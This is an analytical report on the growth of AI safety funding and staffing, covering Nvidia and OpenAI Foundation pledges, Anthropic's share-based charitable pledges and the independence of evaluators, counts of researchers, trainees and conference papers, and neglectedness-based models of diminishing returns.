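The pledge averages $50 million a year, or about £37 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant. That is more than half of the £66 million annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that computing could matter a great deal to a university group with good researchers and no chips. But a university can't pay salaries with it, and a group with too few researchers would leave some of it unused. The dollar value also depends on how Nvidia prices its own technology. If a year's capacity would sell for $50 million but costs Nvidia and its partners $25 million to provide, a table of donations could list either figure.

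Nvidia has commercial reasons to be generous, since researchers who learn to work on its chips tend to keep using them. The same announcement covered the company's plans to invest in five British startups, whose work ranges from quantum computing to drug design, but those investments are not safety funding. APA's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AI's abilities and its safety had to improve together. Huang was out of the job and back in it within six weeks of the announcement, so it would be rash to count all five years of the pledge as money already given.

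The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could eventually give far more than any of these. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its name for helping society withstand the risks of AI. Manifund estimated that the foundation would give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which is 1% of the amount promised. The promise had no deadline, and resilience covers much more than research on controlling AI. The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so it has a financial interest in the company whose risks it may pay people to study.

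### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares began trading the next day at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic, its staff and its founders have promised to give shares away, so the value of those gifts depends on the share price.

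| Promised shares | Value at $83 | Value at $87.64 | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $74 billion | Anthropic has put the shares in the fund |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | $21 billion | TechCrunch's estimate of shares pledged |
| Anthropic's matching of those pledges | $46 billion | $49 billion | TechCrunch's estimate, under a company programme |
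| Seven founders' pledge | $112 billion | $118 billion | Voluntary and revocable |

At the offer price these come to about $250 billion, though the largest part is the least certain. That total is more than 400 times the $566 million that funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to charity. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported that they hold about 1.69 billion shares between them. The figure in its headline is based on the share price from Anthropic's latest private funding round. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the same pledge was worth about $38 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion.

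Anthropic told investors that the pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when to give, how much to give at a time or who should receive it. They could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still control the company, which removes one common reason for founders to hold on to their stock. They jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each founder has a say in how to use it as long as they keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing.

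About half of the staff take part in the employees' programme. For each share an employee pledges to charity, the company adds three if the employee joined early enough, or one if they joined later. If an early employee pledged 1,000 shares, charity would get 4,000, worth about $350,000 at $87.64 a share.

TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1, with roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualifying for the higher rate. If half of 5,300 employees took part, the average pledge would be almost $9 million before matching. Anthropic matches with non-voting shares (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), so it spends no cash. Other shareholders bear the cost because each of their shares becomes a smaller part of the company. Figures that Anthropic gave prospective investors list the programme as a large non-cash expense (Weinberg,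 *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*).

Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund outright. In October it committed 5% of its shares to the fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could make its first addition once the share price reaches about $124.50. Anthropic chose not to make the fund a 501(c)(3), the kind of US nonprofit that can receive tax-deductible gifts, so that it could switch between different forms of giving. The company has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

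### When the money can move

Buyers of newly listed shares usually want a guarantee that insiders won't all sell at once, so most Anthropic shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days. That period ends around 17 May 2027, or somewhat earlier if the company has published its first-quarter results. Many employees can't give away most of their shares before then either. The founders must wait up to 365 days, though they can sell some of their shares after about 180 days.

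Employees' gifts of shares may take time to reach the organisations that do the research. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. The donor puts in shares, takes a tax deduction for that year, and later recommends which organisations should receive the money. The law sets no yearly minimum for these payments, so the money can stay in the account for years before it funds a researcher's salary.

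Some current and former Anthropic employees already have cash to give, because the company let them sell up to $6 billion of shares in a private sale in February 2026. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, apparently because many expected the shares to rise in value. Whether other donors should give before the larger donations arrive depends on how the value of a donated dollar changes as a field grows.

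The wave of donations could also be smaller than the figures in the table. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier ones. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, said that very rich people are often too busy to give much at first. FTX is a precedent for money that never arrived, but Anthropic earns its revenue from real customers. Even if its shares collapsed, a bankruptcy court would not have the grounds that existed in FTX's case for asking charities to return gifts they had already spent.

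### How much might go to AI safety

Anthropic's announcements are a reason to keep expectations for safety funding low. It has committed $200 million to studying and dealing with AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help the nonprofits use AI, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only that donation, 9% of the $440 million total, is aimed at making AI safer.

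The fund seems likely to follow the same pattern. Anthropic gave job losses as its example of a problem the fund might tackle, and mentioned donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) likewise described the fund's purposes as supporting nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact. Anthropic regards safety research as part of its ordinary business, so it has little reason to pay for that research from the fund.

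The founders' pledge had a similar motive. Amodei presented it in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a response to inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". One founder plans to donate to a US government savings scheme for children, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The $112 billion is promised to charity in general, though it could still include large gifts to AI safety.

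Employees are a more promising source of money. Many know safety researchers socially, and nearly 30 registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But effective altruists also give to malaria prevention and animal welfare, and charities outside AI are already preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, has secured investment to build a supply chain for many more phones. Some employees may also reason that their employer spends plenty on AI safety and that their donations will do more good elsewhere.

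Even a small share of this money would change the field. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe roughly estimated that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would match the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from all funders in 2026. A more cautious calculation counts only the Anthropic employees' pledges and matching shares, worth about $70 billion at $87.64 a share. If 5% of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide $350 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025. The 5% in both calculations is a guess.

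### Paying the people who check the companies

Some of the most obvious recipients of Anthropic employees' money are organisations that check companies like Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommends that leading companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, co-founded Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. He acknowledged on LessWrong that Anthropic's employees could become "a major source of donations" to the nonprofits most likely to act as reviewers.

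A reviewer might soften a report for fear of losing a donor, just as an auditor might go easy on the company that pays it. Donors can also influence the field by giving to groups whose outlook they share. If those groups grow while harsher critics stay small, the public will hear fewer harsh criticisms, even if every report is honest. Transformer predicted that little Anthropic money would reach MIRI or PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful models. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

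Gifts of stock make the problem worse than gifts of cash would. The employees' pledges and matching shares come to about 800 million shares, so a 1% fall from a price of $87.64 reduces future donations by roughly $700 million. A safety evaluation that alarmed investors could easily cause such a fall and, in principle, cost charities more than philanthropists gave to all of AI safety in 2025. Even an honest evaluator could feel uneasy about that.

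Organisations have dealt with this in different ways. Transformer collected their policies in March 2026.

| Organisation | Its work | Position on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
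| CAIS, FAR.AI and MIRI | Research, and in some cases campaigning | No published policy on gifts from frontier company employees |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Supports journalists and publishes Transformer | Refuses money from frontier AI companies and, for now, from their employees |

METR told Transformer that it has been much stricter than its rule requires, and that it has turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". The written rule would still let it accept a gift from an engineer who had nothing to do with its evaluations, even one who owned several million dollars' worth of Anthropic shares. Epoch AI's choice is easier to defend than the same choice would be for METR, because Epoch mostly measures what models can do and seldom has to judge whether a company has been careless. But companies care about those measurements too, since customers and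 investors use them to compare models.

An organisation without a published policy may still be willing to criticise AI companies. CAIS organised November's statement calling Anthropic unsafe, and MIRI's president signed it. But a published policy lets readers judge an organisation's independence without waiting for it to criticise a donor.

Donors from inside the companies can reasonably reply that they understand the technology and its risks better than most philanthropists, and that many of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. Karnofsky argues for finding ways to help "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", because a company is far more likely to adopt an easy precaution than one that would make it lose the race. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has strongly criticised effective altruism, would be "very enthusiastic" about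 employees using their money to improve their own industry, since they are experts in it. He also warns that paying people to hold you accountable is risky, and that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is held accountable.

Critics answer that someone with a fortune in Anthropic shares would be inclined to favour cheap precautions. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but Karnofsky could still be right, because the precautions could be both profitable for Anthropic and good for everyone else. One test of the donors' independence is whether any of them fund work that would hurt the company if it succeeded. Amodei's call for slower progress has made that test harder to apply, since an employee can now fund a campaign to slow the whole industry and still be following the chief executive's lead.

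Evaluators who refuse company money still depend on the companies for access to their models. They also have to find other donors, and the largest, Coefficient Giving, has ties to Anthropic too. In 2025 its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit they have not named, so that they would not profit from it personally. That deals with the worry that they might use grants to make themselves richer. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, as the employees' gifts will.

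## Counts of researchers, trainees and papers

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, according to the most detailed headcount of the field. Training programmes turn away most applicants, and safety papers make up a growing share of papers at the leading AI conferences. But AI companies have been hiring faster than safety organisations, so the share of people in AI who work on safety has probably fallen.

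### McAleese's headcount

Stephen McAleese, who also compiled the overview of safety funding, made both estimates in much the same way. McAleese lists the organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Two researchers who each spend half the week on safety count as one FTE. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones.

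| Type of work | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The 2022 total of about 400 matches *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, which gives a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

The growth rates in the table use only the two endpoints. McAleese also fitted exponential curves to the data for every year from 2010 to 2025, which gave growth of 24% a year for technical organisations and 21% a year for technical FTEs. The 21% is lower than the table's 26% partly because it covers a longer period, including the slow years before 2020.

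Another reason is how McAleese estimated headcounts for earlier years. The model uses each organisation's 2025 headcount for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. This makes the early totals too large and the curve too flat. The model counts more than 100 technical FTEs in 2016, whereas 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the whole field at a few dozen full-time people in 2017. McAleese's 2022 model assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding, and produced a fitted growth rate of 28%.

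The 26% figure has a different problem, which is that the 2025 list is more complete than the 2022 one. The technical organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 had about 400 FTEs in 2025. If the field had 400 technical FTEs in 2022, growth since then averaged only 14% a year. That is probably too low, because many of those organisations were smaller in 2022. The number of technical staff has therefore probably grown by between 14% and 30% a year.

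The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is harder to trust. In 2022 McAleese counted only researchers, but the 2025 list includes campaigners at groups such as PauseAI. It also includes 50 FTEs at the EU AI Office, which has only one unit devoted to safety. Another 25 are at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. But the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300 over the same three years, so much of the growth is probably real.

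### People the list leaves out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, said that McAleese's list omitted many Chinese groups and many academics who do safety research without describing it that way. The researcher also said that the list gave the center 10 technical FTEs when the true number was about 18.

McAleese agreed with the point about academics. Someone who spends half the week on alignment and half on ordinary language-model research would not appear in the count. The 2022 estimate included about 80 people under "other", such as independent researchers and academics, so dropping that category makes growth since then look slower than it was. McAleese suspected in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that university safety research had grown faster than the new organisations had.

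Some readers thought the company figures were too low as well. The list has 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. McAleese tried to count only teams that work on safety or interpretability full time, and conceded that this could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, also suggested that the people focused on making AI safe are so few that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

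McAleese had listed one organisation twice, and a revised version of the count has 604 active technical FTEs instead of 620. But a commenter on LessWrong noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen when the list was revised, and inferred that the true number for 2025 was probably 50% to 100% higher than the latest figure, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

No equally detailed count exists for 2026. If the field kept growing by 21% to 40% a year, it would have had roughly 1,300 to 1,500 FTEs by autumn 2026. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, says only a few thousand people are "working to make AI go well". That phrase could cover far more jobs than McAleese's list, so the two figures may be compatible.

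Even by the higher estimates, the number of technical safety staff has grown more slowly than the AI industry. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, an average of 78% a year. Many of those employees sell products or run offices, so this exaggerates the growth in people improving AI models. The number of machine-learning papers, a broader measure, has been doubling roughly every two years, or growing by 41% a year, which is still faster than any of the estimates for technical safety staff.

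### Applicants and places

MATS, a research training programme that began as a student side project, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. In late 2025 Transformer reported that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by one of the people who run MATS, puts growth at 1.8 times a year, which comes to less than sixfold over three years.

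The difference probably comes from the starting point. MATS first took open applications in summer 2022, when it accepted 33% of applicants and had about 31 fellows, which implies about 95 applicants. For summer 2025, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications, about 15 times as many. MATS accepted roughly 7% of the people who completed every stage that summer, but only 4.3% of those who entered the first stage. This implies that about 2,400 people started an application, 25 times as many as applied in 2022. Twentyfold growth is therefore a fair description of the whole period, but the multiple is large mainly because so few people applied in the first year.

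Growth has since slowed. Completed applications for the MATS summer programme rose from 1,184 in 2024 to 2,210 in 2026, or 37% a year. Part of the latest increase may be due to a change in counting, because MATS redesigned its application process for 2026 and may have counted people who would previously have dropped out at a later stage.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows what happened to the 2026 applicants, after removing seven duplicates.

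| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or research group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Mentors ranked only 63 people who did not get an offer from MATS, so with unlimited places and the same rankings, the program would have grown by half. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the field lost 2,000 good researchers because MATS had no room for them. However, mentors knew they could take only one or two fellows each, and they never saw about 1,400 of the applications. Nobody knows how many of those applicants would have done well.

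Places in the field have increased much more slowly than interest. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, applications from mentors were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, faster than those from fellows, while the number of working researchers grew by a factor of only 1.25. Over three years at these rates, applications from fellows would increase almost sixfold, while the number of researchers would only double. MATS turned down nearly three-quarters of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme, so a shortage of volunteers can't fully explain the gap. The post attributes it to a lack of training programmes and of people to found new organisations, though it was written by someone who runs a training programme and so has an obvious reason to favour that explanation.

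MATS has been trying to expand, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. Its *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

Research fellowships in AI safety expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field in 2025 by McAleese's count. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some leave places empty because too few applicants meet their standards. But adding up fellows overstates the number of new researchers, since some people complete several programmes and many fellowships are short or part-time. SPAR, which is remote and pays no stipend, accepted about 300 people in a single round in 2025. Application totals also overstate the number of people applying, because someone who applies to five programmes can be counted five times.

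### Where trainees go

MATS reports that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In an earlier survey of alumni, at least 83% of respondents in every cohort said they worked at an AI safety organisation. MATS warns that only 123 people answered and that those who had done well were more likely to reply, so the 75% is the better figure.

BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. If that rate held for all alumni, 2,500 people would have found such roles, more than twice McAleese's estimate for the whole field. Either BlueDot defines a relevant job much more broadly or McAleese's list is missing many people, and both are likely.

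Neither figure shows how much difference the training made. MATS now accepts about one applicant in eighteen, and the people it accepts would have had good prospects anyway. A fairer test would follow the 63 people on the 2026 waiting list and count how many are working on AI safety a few years later. If 60% were, the programme's main effect would be to make its fellows better at the work, since most of them would have entered the field without it.

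### Papers at the main conferences

Papers are easier to count than people because counting them doesn't require deciding which organisations to include. But the raw number of safety papers is not very informative when all of AI research is growing. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 198 papers in 2017 and about nineteen times as many in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026).

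The share of conference papers about safety, narrowly defined, has risen a great deal. Silva and Oduro used a language model to search the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences for work on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. The number of safety papers grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the total number of papers roughly tripled. Safety's share rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4%. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered AI ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213.

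To check for errors in how a language model had sorted the papers, Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time about which papers to keep for closer study, but only 85% of the time about whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's main aims. One of the researchers reviewed 131 disagreements over labels and judged the original model correct in 96. Errors on that scale could not produce a thirteenfold rise in share.

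In the separate count of three machine-learning conferences, safety's share made almost the same jump, from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, and reached 8.3% in 2026. The two counts are not independent, because they cover many of the same papers and use language models from the same developer.

Broader definitions make the increase look much smaller. *Brainrot* (2026), which includes threats such as information hazards, finds that safety's share of papers at the leading conferences rose from about 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's index searched by keyword for papers on "responsible AI", which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. It found 992 at six conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29%. By Silva and Oduro's totals, those conferences accepted 37% more papers in 2024 than in 2023, so responsible AI's share fell slightly.

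| Papers counted | Definition of safety | Safety papers | Share of all papers | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three machine-learning conferences, 2019 to 2026 | Narrow | 9 to 999 a year | 0.3% to 8.3% | Risen |
| Ten AI conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Narrow | 34 to 1,282 a year | 0.5% to 6.4% | Risen |
| Leading AI conferences, 2022 to 2025 | Broad | About 600 to over 2,000 a year | 9% to 12% | Risen a little |
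| Six AI conferences, 2023 to 2024 | Responsible AI | 992 to 1,278 a year | 11.6% to 10.9% | Fallen slightly |
| All English-language articles, 2017–22 to 2019–24 | Very broad | 30,000 to about 56,000 per six years | 2% to about 3% | Probably risen |

The broad counts start much higher because researchers were already publishing a lot about bias, privacy and robustness before ChatGPT. Work on those subjects has grown about as fast as AI research generally. The new growth is mainly in research on large language models, which the narrow definition covers.

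### All AI research

The last row of the table comes from ETO, whose data cover much more than the big conferences. ETO trained a machine-learning model to recognise safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of research publications. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that safety articles made up 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 2% for 2018 to 2023.

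The unchanged 2% doesn't show the increase in safety's yearly share, because each figure covers six years of research combined. The yearly number of safety articles rose by 315% between 2017 and 2022, to more than four times its starting level. AI research as a whole more than doubled, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. If it grew by a factor of 2.2, safety's share nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022.

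ETO's figures for individual countries imply that about 3% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024 were about safety (56,000 of 1.85 million). ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes changes to the database that could explain some of the apparent rise from 2%. Comparing growth rates within the new data avoids that problem. Safety articles with an American author increased by 66% over the period, while all American AI articles increased by 35%. In China the figures were 365% and 119%. Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries for which ETO lists both rates, so its share has almost certainly risen.

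China still does relatively little AI safety research. It produced 25% of the world's AI articles but 12% of the safety articles. Safety made up about 1.5% of its AI research, compared with 4.5% in the United States. ETO's data leave out articles published only in Chinese, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is.

### More papers than researchers

Safety's share of papers has risen while its share of people has probably fallen, most likely because most safety papers now come from people who are not on McAleese's list. For example, a professor and three doctoral students who are not on the list might publish several safety papers in a year. The ten conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025, more than two for each of the 600 technical FTEs, and many people at the listed organisations publish nothing at conferences. Only about 16% of 2026 conference papers were linked to safety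 organisations or funders, which also fits this explanation.

Safety papers have also not kept up with papers on generative AI, the kind of AI that worries people most. By *Brainrot*'s figures, the leading conferences published about 900 papers on generative AI in 2022 and about 9,000 in 2025. There were roughly seven safety papers for every ten on generative AI in 2022 and about two for every ten in 2025. Some of the 2022 safety papers were probably about other kinds of AI, so the real fall in this ratio may be smaller.

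The growth has also been concentrated in a few subjects. In Silva and Oduro's data, 72% of safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about AI systems that scheme or deceive, keeping control of an untrustworthy AI system, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. There are 101 such papers out of 2,328 in the three-conference count, which runs a year later and covers fewer venues.

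Those numbers understate the work on catastrophic risk. Each paper is counted under only one main subject, so a paper that studies the inside of a model in order to catch it deceiving people may be counted elsewhere. Much of the work also never reaches a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers in a hurry publish reports and blog posts instead. Even so, not every part of the field is crowded, although safety has reached 8.3% of conference papers. Over eight years, the three largest machine-learning conferences accepted nine papers mainly about AI control.

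## How growth in a field changes the value of additional effort: the theory

Funding for AI safety was roughly sixty times as large in 2025 as in 2017. How much this growth has reduced the value of an extra dollar depends on how fast returns diminish as a field grows, and on whether the research has become more useful since 2017. Returns usually diminish because people take the best opportunities first.

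### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving created a framework for comparing causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these into three ratios.

| Factor | Ratio | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Good done ÷ % of the problem solved | 10,000 units of good for each 1% solved |
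| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | 0.01% solved for each 1% increase |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollars | 1% increase for each $5 million |

Multiplying the ratios together cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar. In the example, $5 million raises the field's resources by 1%, which solves 0.01% of the problem and does 100 units of good, or 20 units per million dollars. If the field had $10 million a year instead of $500 million, a 1% increase would cost $100,000, and each million dollars would do fifty times as much good.

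*Against neglectedness* objects that quantities which cancel can't matter, since the number of dragons in Westeros, the setting of *Game of Thrones*, would cancel too. The formula would also require dividing by zero for a field with no resources. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), then at Oxford, granted in a talk that the algebra was trivial but said the three parts were easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

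Grant records show neglectedness fairly well, but nobody has measured what share of the AI safety problem a doubling of resources would solve. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns that rough calculations of importance, tractability and neglectedness can become "conclusion-laundering", in which an author's existing opinion is made to look like a result. Comparing a field with its own past carries less of this risk, since it requires estimating only how much each factor has changed.

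Neglect is also weaker evidence that additional funding would be valuable when other funders are well informed. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that if those funders were perfectly rational and shared a donor's values, they would already have funded the best opportunities and would have had a good reason to leave the rest unfunded. In 2011 most philanthropists had never considered AI safety, so its lack of funding was little evidence about its merits. If specialist grant-makers don't fund a subject in 2026, they may have considered and rejected it.

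### The logarithmic case

80,000 Hours thinks returns to work on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically, so every doubling of resources does the same amount of good. If R is the field's resources, the total value of its work is k ln R, where k is a constant that combines importance and tractability. One more dollar is then worth the derivative of that total, k/R. Each doubling of R adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, but costs twice as much as the one before.

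Manifund's July total for 2025, $554 million, is 62 times the $9 million forecast for 2017 (63 times using the later total of $566 million). If k has not changed, the marginal dollar in 2025 did 1/62 as much good as in 2017. On 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, AI safety fell from about 8 to about 4.5.

Returns may diminish more slowly. If total value grows with the square root of R, marginal value is inversely proportional to the square root of R, and the same growth in funding reduces the value of an additional dollar by a factor of only about eight.

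| Period | Yearly funding | Fall in marginal value, logarithmic | Fall in marginal value, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2025 | $9 million to $554 million | 62-fold | 8-fold |
| 2017 to 2026 | $9 million to $1.85 billion | 206-fold | 14-fold |

The 2026 row uses Manifund's forecast of commitments, some of which will pay for work in later years, so it overstates the fall.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

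Cotton-Barratt begins with a single problem that nobody knows how to solve, and which is solved only once total spending reaches an unknown threshold. Suppose a safety problem might take anywhere from $100 million to $100 billion, and each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the threshold. The range covers about ten doublings, so each doubling of total spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The doubling from $100 million to $200 million costs $100 million, while the doubling from $10 billion to $20 billion costs $10 billion for the same gain.

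In this case the logarithm comes from not knowing how hard the problem is. Failure reduces that uncertainty a little. If researchers have spent $1 billion without success, the threshold must lie between $1 billion and $100 billion, and doubling that spending has about a 15% chance of reaching it.

Returns can also be logarithmic when a field has many problems that differ in cost. Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, and the expensive ones are no more valuable than the cheap ones. Solving each group brings the same benefit, but the cost rises from $10 million to $100 million to $1 billion.

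This is roughly true even if researchers don't choose their problems well. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field that worked on all its problems at once, with 200 problems, each 5% harder than the last. When resources doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal value fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the 2 that a logarithm predicts. With only 100 problems, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because effort was concentrating on the few problems that remained. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, as a dependable method of controlling very capable AI might be.

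Evidence from other fields gives some support for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States have followed the same pattern, though possibly for other reasons. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in young fields. AI safety was a young field in 2017, so the fall in marginal value by 2025, before accounting for any change in k, may lie between the eightfold and 62-fold figures.

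### Thresholds, set-up costs and missing people

Work on some problems yields almost nothing until the solution is complete. *Against neglectedness* calls these clustered value problems and gives the example of AI that would be catastrophic even if its goals were only slightly wrong. Every hour of work needed for the solution is equally necessary, so later hours are worth as much as earlier ones. Cotton-Barratt's model allows for such problems as long as nobody knows how much work the solution requires, since each dollar might be the one that completes it.

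Sometimes people do know roughly where the threshold is. Raising the budget for a worldwide vaccination campaign from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could decide whether the campaign succeeds. A system for checking that countries keep to an AI treaty may also have a threshold, because one that misses half the large data centres might reassure nobody. Most safety research depends less on reaching a threshold, since a better test or monitoring method can be useful on its own.

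A very young field may even have increasing returns. *A cause can be too neglected* describes the difficulties of starting from nothing, including a lack of earlier work to build on and experienced people to hire. That fits the Singularity Institute in 2011, which had no immediate plans for more money. The formula k/R implies that a dollar is extraordinarily valuable to such a small field, so it probably exaggerates how good the early opportunities were and how much they have declined since.

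Anyone using the formula must also decide what R measures. 80,000 Hours uses current yearly spending, but Cotton-Barratt's model uses all the resources ever put into the problem. The choice makes little difference while spending grows at a steady exponential rate, because the yearly figure and the running total then rise by the same proportion, but it matters once growth stops. If funding had grown steadily to $554 million a year and then stayed there, the running total would triple in five years. The marginal dollar would lose two-thirds of its value over that time by Cotton-Barratt's measure and none by the yearly measure.

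The better measure depends on the type of work. Past spending on theory counts in full because a mathematical proof remains valid. But new models need testing before release every year, and tests from 2023 are of limited use on models from 2026.

Money and people may also be scarce at different times. A reply to *Against neglectedness* suggested measuring a field's resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. With logarithmic returns, the marginal value of a researcher then depends only on the number of researchers, and the marginal value of a dollar only on the amount of funding. By McAleese's headcount, the number of people rose 2.75-fold from 2022 to 2025. Funding rose about sevenfold from 2023 to 2025, partly because the later total is more complete. On these figures, the value of an extra researcher has fallen much more slowly than the value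 of an extra dollar.

That calculation assumes researchers are interchangeable. *Against neglectedness* disputes this, arguing that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, so a person's fit with a field can matter more than how crowded the field is.

### What may have raised k

All these estimates of the fall assume that k has stayed the same since 2017, which is unlikely. Three independent improvements would cancel a 62-fold fall if each made the work about four times as valuable, or an eightfold fall if each doubled its value.

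Researchers can now experiment on capable models. In 2017, someone who worried that an AI system might deceive its makers had no system that could do so in any interesting way, so they had to reason about hypothetical ones. Experiments let researchers discard bad ideas, which makes the remaining work more productive. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to notice this change.

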